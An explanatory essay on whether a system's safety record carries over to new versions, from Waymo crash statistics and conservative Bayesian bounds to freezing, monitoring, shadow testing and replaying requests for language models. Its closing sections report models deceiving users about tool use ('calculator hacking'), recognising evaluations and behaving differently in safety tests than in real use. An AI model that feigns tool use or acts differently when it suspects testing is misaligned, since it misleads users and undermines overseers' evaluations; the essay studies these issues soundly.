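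Comparing Waymo's current record with an earlier study shows how well the record predicted later releases. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. Waymo's cars had been in three injury crashes, a rate 85% below the human one, although with so few crashes the true reduction could have been anywhere from 51% to 98%. More than 97% of Waymo's present mileage came later, and the reduction is now 82%. The two figures are not exactly comparable because the method for estimating the human rate has changed. Still, it would have been correct to predict in 2023 that later releases would on average do about as well. This is probably the best evidence for crediting a developer's process.

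Waymo pools miles across releases mainly because dividing them would leave too few for each release to detect differences reliably. It adds that recent releases account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown, and that researchers routinely pool data on older safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. Waymo also claims some credit for its process, saying the results build confidence that the process "will yield similar safety impact results" in new areas.

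But Waymo evaluates the safety of each new release separately before using it on the road. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explain that a company considering an update can use only methods that predict performance, such as simulation, because crash records cannot establish safety before deployment. Waymo also had a specialist on board when it began driving its sixth-generation system in a different car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, in July 2026, even though systems with the same name had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

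### The objection to adding up the miles

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that using these mileage totals to estimate a fatality rate assumes software updates never create a new defect. He considers this assumption wildly favourable to Waymo, since real updates do create defects.

When Koopman was writing, Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show at 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. Koopman calculated that this would take about 20 years. That estimate is now obsolete because the fleet has grown, and by June 2026 Waymo had driven nine-tenths of the distance. Waymo still considers the mileage too small to judge fatal crashes separately.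 The objection about updates also still applies, because a defect introduced in a new release could not have caused a crash in any of the earlier miles.

Koopman does not think each release needs hundreds of millions of new miles. Streetsblog's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) quotes him as saying it would be "unreasonable to expect" the American road safety regulator to drive each car a billion miles for every software release. He adds that the aviation regulator does not do this for aircraft either. He and Waymo agree that approval of a new release has to rest on something other than that release's own crash record.

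For common crashes, though, a release could build up a useful record of its own fairly soon. At Waymo's average rate, a release that drove 5 million miles would have three or four injury crashes. If it had four, that would show with 95% confidence that its rate was no more than about 1.8 per million miles, half the human rate. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a release running on the whole fleet might reach 5 million miles within a few weeks. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Only the requirement for fatal crashes is so large that a single release will probably never meet it.

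*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, accepts that researchers could compare a driving system with its own earlier versions. It also asks developers to publish more detailed mileage. The files on Waymo's safety page currently break down mileage by location but not by software release, so outsiders cannot compare versions.

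Reporting the software version is not yet a standard requirement for researchers. In *RAVE checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) give 15 recommendations for studies of driverless-car safety, drawn up by people from universities, insurers and driverless-car companies. They ask researchers to specify which deployment they studied and when, because the technology changes quickly, and they warn against applying one manufacturer's results to another. Their examples of details to report include the company, dates, vehicle and location, but not the software version. The list is open-ended, and adding the version would be a simple improvement.

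### What the average of past releases supports

Pooled miles do support a definite claim. If release i drove mᵢ miles with a crash rate of λᵢ, the total number of crashes divided by the total mileage estimates

pooled rate = (m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … + m_kλ_k) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)

The average crash rate of past releases gives more weight to those that drove further. The usual confidence interval for this average remains valid even if the releases differ greatly, as long as crashes occur independently. Waymo can therefore say with high confidence that its cars, taken together, have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. A city needs this average to know whether the service has reduced injuries so far.

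The average across releases can hide a bad one. Suppose one release had driven 5 million miles with no safety advantage over human drivers, while all the others performed at Waymo's present average. That release would have been in about 19 injury crashes instead of three or four, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

Airbags show the same problem on a larger scale. According to figures cited by Scanlon and colleagues, frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017, but airbags had killed about 320 people by the start of 2009. Some early designs were dangerous to certain occupants, and manufacturers later changed them. These totals are good evidence that airbags were worth having, but they would not have helped an engineer decide whether a particular new design was safe.

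A company choosing a language model can use a family's pooled record in the same way. If the developer has counted failures properly, the record shows how well its models have served customers on average, and a good average is a sensible reason to consider the next one. But the average mostly reflects the versions that received the most requests, and it includes no data from a version released this morning.

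## Carrying credit over to a version believed to be no worse

A developer can make a narrower claim, about the newest version and the one it replaces, rather than about a whole model family. The new version usually takes over the same job, and the developer has some reason to think it is at least as good. A rule that restarts the count of service at zero takes no account of either fact. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say one might reasonably call the rule in IEC 61508 "too Draconian". Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant evidence, only a little less so, though it is hard to work out how much less. They are most concerned about wasting this evidence when the target is so strict that a version's own record will never be long enough to show that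 it meets the target.

### Rules that already accept "no worse"

Shapiro reports in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that about 98% of the medical devices that need a review before sale in the United States go through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer picks a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this as "at least as safe and effective as the predicate". Both devices must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

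French law has a similar test for metros, trams and local railways. A new or modified system must be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what existed before or to comparable systems elsewhere. The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) applies the test to local passenger lines. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state agency for the safety of guided transport, says the test covers every modification, however minor. An operator who argues by comparison needs a reference system with a good record, a full understanding of that system's limits and conditions of use, and proof that the list of differences between the two systems is complete. The operator may not offset a higher risk of derailments or fires with a lower risk to individual pedestrians.

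The same principle now applies to automated road vehicles. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) allows the operator to do a specific safety study instead if no comparable system exists. A retrained language model would fail the requirement for a complete list of differences, because nobody can list all the changes in its behaviour.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes a version of this idea. A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation for a particular systemic risk, such as large cyberattacks, if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. To qualify, the model must bring no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference on capability tests (apart from minor increases that do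 not matter), and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

A more capable successor will therefore usually not qualify, however carefully the developer trained it. The rule works better for smaller versions of the same model. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once and demonstrates the safety of the largest. Applying that result to the two smaller models makes sense for risks that grow with ability, but not for reliability, because a less capable model may well make more mistakes.

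### Reasoning from the worst case

All these rules end in a yes or a no. To get a failure probability instead, an assessor can use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for each value the failure probability might have. Test results then shift those probabilities. As with the two-stage model of a family, the evidence seldom justifies one complete prior, and a convenient guess can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids the guess:

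1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as "I am 99% sure that this system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands".
2. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with those statements.
3. The assessor updates each of these priors with the test results.
4. The assessor reports the worst answer that any of them gives.

Mathematicians can usually find the worst prior without trying them all. It tends to put all the probability on a few values, which looks odd, but Salako and Muhammad point out that this prior does not represent what the assessor believes. The assessor believes only the statements in the first step. The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

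Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to two systems, an old system A and a new system B that does the same job in the same conditions. They write c for the assessor's confidence in improvement:

c = P(B's failure probability ≤ A's failure probability)

Despite the name, B only has to be no worse. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that A's failure probability is at most 0.001, and c is 0.9. There is a 1% doubt about A and a 10% doubt about B. In the worst case these doubts do not overlap, so both beliefs are true with a probability of only 0.89. If both are true, B fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. In the remaining 0.11, the assessor has said nothing to rule out that B fails every time. Before any test, the worst-case expected failure probability is therefore

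0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

Averaged over all the uncertainty, the chance that B fails on its next demand is about one in nine, despite strong confidence in A and in the improvement.

A few tests help enormously, because a system that always fails cannot handle even one demand. Suppose B handles n demands without failure. The 0.11 of doubt now does most damage at some value z that is bad but could plausibly have survived the tests. The expected failure probability becomes

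[0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ]

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. After ten clean demands the worst z is about 0.096, since a system that bad still has a 37% chance of handling all ten. The bound falls to 0.005. After 1,000 clean demands z is about 0.002 and the bound is 0.00104. The table shows what happens with other values of c. Littlewood and colleagues give several of these figures, and the others follow from their formula.

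| Confidence in improvement, c | Before any test | After 10 clean demands | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.028 | 0.0039 | 0.0013 |

A's record is most valuable when B has handled few demands. After ten clean demands, an assessor who ignored A's record and initially treated every failure probability as equally likely would expect B to fail on 1 in 12 demands. With A's record and a c of 0.9, the figure is 1 in 195. After 1,000 clean demands, both assessors would arrive at about 1 in 1,000, because B's own record would be enough by then. The early advantage could last for the whole life of a reactor trip system that acts once a year, but a busy chatbot would receive enough demands to erase it in an hour.

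The assessor can also reduce the bound with one more justified belief. If earlier tests show that B fails on at most 1 in 100 demands, the worst case before any further testing falls from 0.11 to 0.002.

### Why the bound stops at A's level

However many demands B handles, the bound in this example never falls below 0.001. After a million demands without a failure, the ordinary formula would give an upper bound on the failure probability of about 1 in 330,000 at 95% confidence, but the worst-case assessor's bound would still be 1 in 1,000.

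This happens because "at most" and "no worse" both allow equality. The assessor's claim that A's failure probability is at most 0.001 is true if it is exactly 0.001, and B is no worse than A if the two are equal. The worst prior therefore puts the whole 0.89 on both systems having a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and none of it on anything better. Test results can move probability only among values that already have some in the prior. Littlewood and colleagues themselves call this an "unhelpfully bullish way to be cautious".

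The assessor can remove the floor by stating a belief that A may have no faults at all. Suppose the assessor gives this a 50% chance. With c at 0.9, there is then at least a 40% chance that both systems are faultless, and each clean demand makes this more likely. The bound falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 clean demands and 0.000037 after 10,000, and continues towards zero. A 10% chance that A is faultless would not be enough, because all of it could coincide with the 10% chance that B is worse.

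Such a belief may be reasonable for a very simple reactor protection system, but it is not for a language model with even one dangerous failure on record, because that failure proves that the model has a fault.

An assessor who knows A well enough to give a complete set of probabilities for its failure rate can improve on the simple bound without assuming perfection. In one example, the assessor expects A to fail on about 1 in 1,000 demands but thinks it may be much better. The floor then drops to about 1 in 9,500 if c is 0.9, and to about 1 in 99,000 if c is 0.99.

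Littlewood and colleagues prove that the simpler approach, using the probabilities for A as the prior for B, is optimistic even if B is certainly no worse. In another of their examples, c is 1 and B handles 100,000 demands without failure. Reusing A's probabilities gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 112,000, while the worst case is 1 in 38,000. B might match A exactly when A is good and be better only when A is bad. A clean record for B is then weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if B had A's full chance of being excellent.

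Using the old record properly can take more testing than ignoring it. With c at 0.9, supporting a claim of about 1 failure in 8,800 demands takes 100,000 failure-free demands, while the ordinary formula needs only about 40,000 at 99% confidence. With c at 1, the same 100,000 demands support a claim of 1 in 38,000, for which the ordinary formula needs 175,000. The comparison is rough because one method limits an average and the other gives a confidence level, but it shows that the amount of testing needed depends heavily on c.

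### When more history for the old system reduces confidence in the new one

A longer clean record for A ought to be good news for B. In the 2021 paper, Salako and colleagues found that this is true only up to a point. The assessor in their example wants to claim that B fails no more than once in 100 million runs, which is roughly the rate of fatal crashes per mile for human drivers. The developers aimed for one failure in 10 billion runs, and the assessor is 90% confident that A achieved this and 95% confident that B is no worse than A. Before B has run at all, the paper's formula gives these results:

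| Failure-free runs of A | Worst-case confidence that B meets the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 100 million | 91% |
| 529 million | 94% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 50 billion | 10% |

Confidence peaks at 529 million runs. With two other versions of the assessor's beliefs, the best length is 460 million and 475 million.

The rise occurs because a long clean record makes it very unlikely that A is unreliable, and B is probably no worse. If A failed on average once in 100 million runs, it would almost certainly have failed during 529 million. At the peak, B needs only about 18 million clean runs of its own to bring confidence to 95%. An assessor with no predecessor to rely on, but with 90% confidence that B met the developers' target, would need 75.5 million.

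The fall comes from the 5% doubt about the improvement. The worst prior puts all of that doubt on one combination, in which A is practically faultless and B just misses the limit. This hardly matters at first. But a system that fails once in 10 billion runs would be expected to fail five times in 50 billion, so if A completes 50 billion runs without a failure, it is probably far better than its target. Under the worst prior, B is inadequate when A is practically faultless.

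Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would not normally support such a belief. They agree, but point out that nothing the assessor has stated rules the belief out. The assessor may have left out relevant knowledge or made a mistake in turning the evidence into statements. The strange prior may also be an extreme case of others that are quite plausible. One remedy is for the assessor to state that the probability of B being no worse than A does not depend on how good A is. If the evidence justifies this, a clean record for A cannot lower the assessor's confidence that B is no worse. Salako and colleagues do not fully solve that case.

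The objectionable belief is more plausible than it looks for a retrained language model. The more dependable A was, the fewer faults an update has to correct and the more working behavior it can break, so an assessor should not assume that c stays the same as A's record grows.

### Grounds for believing in an improvement

Everything depends on having a good reason for c. Salako and colleagues give six examples, which differ in how well they suit a language model:

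| Reason to think B is no worse than A | What could make it wrong | Can a retrained model offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods and staff built B to the same specification | B is an unusually poor product of a good process, or A an unusually good product of a worse one | In part, but the model has no full specification and its training method may be new |
| B is A with known defects removed | The repair introduces a new fault | Weakly, because retraining can change any answer |
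| B is A with an independent safety monitor added | The addition interferes with A | Only if the developer leaves the model itself unchanged |
| A's tests contained more of the demands that its hardware is known to handle badly | Engineers misjudged which demands are difficult, or the test generator was faulty | No, because this compares two uses of one system |
| A's tests contained more of the demands on which software faults are usually common | The pattern holds for similar systems on average but not for this one | No, for the same reason |
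| An off-the-shelf product moves to a use with fewer stressful inputs | The product turns out to be less reliable there, perhaps seriously so | No, for the same reason |

The last three reasons work because the mathematics is the same whether the system or its use changes. Littlewood and colleagues cite the reuse of Ariane 4's inertial platform in Ariane 5 as a famous case in which people wrongly believed the new use was no more demanding.

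The monitor is the best of the six because its effect follows from how the system works. Suppose the landlord whose model picks out reports of gas leaks adds ordinary code that also forwards every message containing the word "gas" to an engineer. The code can only add to the messages the engineer sees. It may cause false alarms, but the new system, B, can miss a gas leak only if the old one, A, would have missed it too. B's failures are therefore a subset of A's, whatever they are and however often they occur. Some doubt remains, for example about whether the extra messages might overwhelm the engineer.

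A developer who fine-tunes the same model on the leaks it missed can claim only to have removed known defects. This is a weaker reason to believe the new version is no worse, because it may have regressed on other reports. Salako and colleagues would base the doubt on how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest a c of 0.5 for ordinary bug fixes, arguing that this should be cautious because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse.

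The argument from better methods is similar to the argument from a model family's record, and supports a high c only if the new method has already produced several good models.

### What value of c the evidence would allow

Littlewood and colleagues chose their values of c arbitrarily and knew of no real case in which anyone had estimated it. The studies of regressions in language models do not estimate c either. The values below come from applying the 2020 model to those studies' results and are not a published finding.

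For average accuracy, c could be around 0.8 or 0.9, since accuracy rose in nine of the ten comparisons in Sheng and Lu's results for difficult questions and arithmetic. However, the ten results are not independent and come from small models.

The evidence is worse for safety. In the rule-breaking tests by Li and colleagues, only five of nine families improved, and the two changes that were clearly larger than chance were both for the worse. An assessor with no other evidence could hardly justify a c much above 0.5.

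Neither figure suits an old version that was already very dependable. If the old version failed on 1 in 100,000 demands, the new one can break no more than 1 in 100,000 cases and still be no worse. The smallest loss in Sheng and Lu's arithmetic tests was 2.6% of the correct answers, and even a thousandth of that share would be 1 in 38,000, which is still over that limit. Without direct evidence about regressions on the task itself, c could therefore be well below 0.5, and would be lowest where the old version had the best record.

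The old record still helps when c is low. With c at 0.5 and the old version's failure probability at most 1 in 1,000, a hundred demands without a failure bring the new version's expected failure probability down to about 1 in 260, compared with 1 in 102 for an assessor who ignores the old record. But for a retrained model, no reasonable c is high enough to support a useful claim before the new version has handled any demands. The developer has to run it on realistic requests first, with a reliable way of recognising failures.

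These calculations also assume that the demands are independent, and Salako and Zhao warn that in the worst case even slight correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic. Both the 2020 and 2021 results cover only tests in which B had no failures. Salako and colleagues consider this reasonable for critical systems, because engineers usually repair such software after a failure and assess it again from the start. They leave the case with failures in both versions to future work. A general-purpose model, however, will seldom get through a large test without a failure.

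### Repeating the argument at every release

A developer that releases a new version every eight weeks would want to use this argument repeatedly. Suppose it is 90% confident that each version is no worse than the one before. The probability that the third version is no worse than the first is then guaranteed to be only at least 80%, because the two 10% doubts could add up to 20%. After ten updates the guaranteed minimum is zero, because the doubts could add up to 100%. With 99% confidence at each step, the minimum after ten updates would be 90%.

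Small losses can also add up. No finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal, so a rule for approving updates usually allows a margin. If each update may lose half a percentage point of accuracy, ten updates could lose five points without any of them breaking the rule. Statisticians who study drug trials call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined the problem after the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a procedure agreed in advance.

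Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies. One simple policy compares each update with the currently approved version, so performance can decline a little with each update. Another compares each update with the original version, which lets a manufacturer replace a much improved version with one that is only about as good as the original. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that didn't limit bad approvals over the whole series of updates. Two policies that the researchers designed to set such a limit reduced the drift without blocking many useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same, which a developer of a general-purpose model can't count on.

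Regulators' rules differ on whether these comparisons can be chained. A 510(k) predicate may have reached the market through comparison with an earlier device, so a chain can grow long. Under the European code of practice, a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code appeared. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled another therefore seems not to qualify as a reference for a later model. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

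A developer could do the same for reliability by keeping one thoroughly tested version as a fixed reference and comparing every release with it directly. The doubts would then not accumulate from one release to the next. The developer would still need to compare each release with the one before it, to avoid losing improvements made since the reference version.

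## Ways to keep or rebuild a service record

A company that relies on a language model's service history can keep using the version that history covers, or design its system so that safety no longer depends on the model. If it wants a new version, it can build a new record faster than ordinary use would, and it can test the new version on old requests.

| Option | Conditions it restores | Main cost | Who does it |
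|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the version | The same item | Missed fixes and improvements | The customer |
| A fixed monitor around the model | All four, for the monitor | Extra equipment and false alarms | The company that runs the system |
| Changes approved in advance | None | A set of tests for every update | The manufacturer, with a regulator |
| Parallel running and staged release | All four, with a new record | Weeks of delay and two versions to run | The customer |
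| Replay of recorded requests | The same item and enough service, for the recorded kind of use | Computing, and graders that recognise failures | Whoever holds the old requests |

Suppose a water company uses a language model to set the chlorine dose at each of 500 small treatment works once an hour, based on instrument readings and staff notes. Too little chlorine lets germs survive and too much is harmful to drink, so a badly wrong dose in either direction is a dangerous failure.

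### Freezing the version

The water company can ask the developer for a snapshot, a fixed model whose weights the developer promises not to change. OpenAI describes its snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent, and Anthropic promises in its documentation that a snapshot is identical on every platform that offers it. These promises do not cover the whole version. The company can freeze its own system prompt, tools and settings, but the developer runs the serving software and can change it without renaming the snapshot.

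Providers also retire snapshots, often after little more than a year. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, but customers cannot use those weights if nobody is serving them.

If the developer has published the weights, the company can run the model on its own computers and freeze everything, including the processors and the serving software. Nobody else can then retire the model, but the company has to pay for the hardware, stock identical replacements and handle security itself.

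Freezing a version to keep its service record also keeps its faults. A company that stayed with Claude Mythos 5 for this reason, for example, would have missed the much better sandbox behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Attackers also have more time to study a version that never changes. If somebody publishes a prompt that defeats its safeguards, the old record is no evidence about that prompt, because nobody had used it before.

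The company can make some fixes without losing its whole service record. If it blocks the new prompt with a filter in ordinary code, engineers can show that every other message still reaches the model unaltered. The effects of a security patch to the serving software are harder to isolate. The company would still have to install the patch and then test whether the model's answers have changed, because preserving the record does not justify leaving a known vulnerability open.

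### Letting a monitor earn the credit

The company could instead let the model change freely and add a simple safeguard that stays the same. At each treatment works, a separate sensor measures the chlorine in the treated water, and a few lines of ordinary code close the outlet valve if the reading is outside fixed limits. The sensor, code and valve now perform the safety function.

As Morikawa and Matsubara read the standards, the model then counts as a non-safety-related component, and the monitor takes on the SIL the model would otherwise have needed. This works only if the model and monitor are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for causes that could disable both at once, such as a shared power supply, and for ways a failure of the model could spread to the monitor.

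Morikawa and Matsubara call the monitor the "most applicable in practical development" of their five approaches. But its total score is worse than that of proven in use (7 against 5, where lower is better), mainly because the extra equipment gets the worst mark for hardware cost. The monitor is still the better choice for a model that its developer retrains every few weeks.

A simple monitor can realistically meet all four conditions. Its code may stay the same for years, and engineers can trigger it deliberately to see whether the valve closes. If the sensor sends a 12-bit number and the code keeps nothing in memory between readings, they can test the code on all 4,096 possible readings, so that part needs no statistical evidence.

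The model still affects the risk, because each dangerous mistake it makes is a demand on the monitor. Suppose the monitor fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If the old model sets a dangerous dose once a year at each treatment works, bad water gets through at each works about once in 1,000 years. If a new version does so every week, bad water gets through about once in 19 years, even though the monitor works as well as before. The company therefore needs a limit on how often the model may trigger the monitor, such as taking the model out of service after the second shutdown in a year. It also has to check that a new version cannot cause a hazard that the sensor does not measure.

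Many tasks have no quantity as easy to check as a chlorine level. For example, no simple rule can detect whether a summary of an inspection report has left out a cracked weld. In such cases developers often use another language model as the monitor, a practice that *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes as common for AI agents. That monitor can also make mistakes, and its developer may replace it as often as the model it watches. It therefore needs a service record too, which is difficult to keep for the same reasons.

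### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can get permission for some updates before they build them. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
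- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the protocol controls the risks

Suppose the FDA has approved a plan that lets a manufacturer retrain its fracture-detection device on X-rays from new scanners and put the new version into use if it finds at least 95% of the fractures in a set of 2,000. The test is the same no matter how long the previous version was in use or how many X-rays it read. The approval covers a procedure for making and testing new versions, some of which do not exist yet, so it is not service credit.

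The law also prevents one kind of gradual decline. A manufacturer that wants to show that a later device is substantially equivalent to this one must compare the later device with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a version updated under the plan.

Plans of this kind suit products with a narrow task, where the manufacturer can say in advance what will change and which test would reveal a problem. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot describe its next release so precisely, but could still set the pass mark before seeing the results, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

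### Running the new version beside the old

A customer can also gain operating experience with a new version without letting it do harm. In parallel running, often called shadow testing, both versions receive every request, but only the old version's answers take effect. At the treatment works, the new version would calculate a dose every hour, but the pump would still deliver the old version's dose.

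The company first needs a target. Another of the approaches that Morikawa and Matsubara discuss is to measure a component's failure rate directly and measure it again after each retraining. They adapt a formula from a specification for safety sensors, which amounts to

failure probability per demand < L / D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. If the treatment works have no monitor and the model itself must meet SIL 1, L is 1 in 100,000. With one dose an hour, D is 1, so the model may get no more than 1 dose in 100,000 dangerously wrong. By the 3/p rule, that takes 300,000 doses without a dangerous failure, at 95% confidence.

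All 500 treatment works together need 12,000 doses a day. The company might proceed like this:

| Stage | Treatment works using the new version's doses | Clean doses needed | Time | Failure probability supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | 0 | 300,000 | 25 days | 1 in 100,000, for doses that never reached the water |
| First release | 5 | 300 | 2.5 days | 1 in 100 |
| Second release | 50 | 3,000 | 2.5 days | 1 in 1,000 |
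| Full release | 500 | 300,000 | 25 days | 1 in 100,000 |

The count starts again after parallel running because the new version has not yet had to deal with the consequences of its own decisions. Small releases limit the damage if it handles them badly. A version that fails on 1 in 100 live doses would cause about one dangerous dose a day at five treatment works, compared with 120 a day if the company switched all 500 at once. The company should choose the five at random or make sure they are typical, since results from five modern plants with clean river water would be a poor guide to the rest.

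After any dangerous failure, the company would return to the old version, so it must keep that version available. A corrected version would start again with parallel running.

The sequence takes 55 days. A customer who started on the day Anthropic announced a retirement, with 60 days' notice, would finish five days before the retirement. The calculation assumes that every hourly dose is an independent demand. If conditions at each treatment works hardly change during a day, 24 doses provide little more evidence than one, and the sequence would take more than three and a half years.

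During parallel running, somebody also has to recognise the new version's mistakes. An inexpensive method is to compare the two versions' doses and have an engineer examine every large difference. This misses a dangerous dose only if the old version made much the same mistake, so it misses them no more often than the old version fails. If the old record supports a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000, that is also the limit for dangerous doses the method misses. If the engineer finds no dangerous dose among 300,000 from the new version, the limit for those the method would catch is 1 in 100,000 as well. The new version's failure probability is then at most the sum of the two limits, or 1 in 50,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so their sum has at least 90%.

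### Replaying recorded requests

Even when the answers in an old service record no longer count as evidence, a developer can run the old requests through the new version and record its failures. In the formula for the probability of failure on demand, this keeps the old P, the mix of inputs, and measures F for the new version. The old requests form a test set drawn from real use, including requests that a test writer would not have thought of.

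OpenAI has tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
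3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the known kinds.
5. After release, run the same count on real conversations and compare.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, such as deceiving users about the use of tools, before they looked at the real figures. Across all the releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Replay was also better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts selected because they had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 and the existing tests in seven.

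A more informative test compares replay with the assumption that the new version keeps the old one's rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that replay was closer to the actual rates in only 11 of the 20 categories, and no better on average by the measure they had chosen in advance. But replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The old rates were a reasonable guess where behaviour had stayed much the same, but a developer cannot know in advance which categories those will be.

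Replay also made some large errors. One involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what people asked mattered less than one might fear. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold when a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

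The method is also limited to fairly common failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Replaying more requests would help if the graders recognise the failures.

OpenAI has an advantage here because it holds the conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts from it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. A customer that has kept its own requests is in a better position than either, since those requests come from the use it cares about. It should replay them on both versions and compare the results before the old version is retired.

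### When actions change what happens next

Replay stops matching real service when the new version's action affects its next input. If the new version adds more chlorine than the old one at nine o'clock, the recorded reading for ten o'clock is not the one it would have received in service. Replay can still test each hour's decision separately, but it can miss errors that accumulate. Suppose the new version always adds 2% more chlorine than the previous hour's dose. In the replay, each dose would be only 2% above the recorded one. In service, the dose would be 61% too high after a day. Parallel running has the same weakness, because the old version's doses determine the readings.

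Agents often run into this problem because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If a new version has a 99% chance of taking the same action as the old one at each step, it has a 37% chance of still matching the record after 100 steps and a 5% chance after 300. Once it diverges, the record contains no reply to its next command. The developer could let it act on real systems instead, but the test could then cause the harm it was meant to predict.

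Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the missing replies. They worked from about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and replies, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then gave a separate model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them; random guessing would give 50%.

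The result is impressive, but a simulated reply can be plausible and still wrong. A simulated database might report that a deletion succeeded when the real one would have rejected it, and the agent's next ten steps would then be based on a deletion that could not have happened. For an agent whose mistakes could be dangerous, replay is better for finding faults than for supporting a claim that the failure probability is low.

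### Models that notice tests

Another advantage of replay over invented tests is that models find it harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or a test, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests. Most of the conventional tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and similar signs in their format.

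Some models consider, without being asked, whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This matters for a service record because any sign of a test is part of the input. If the model responds to that sign, the test samples inputs that never occur in use, and the same-use condition fails.

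A model that notices a test does not necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. Some models had apparently guessed the purpose wrongly and acted on the guess.

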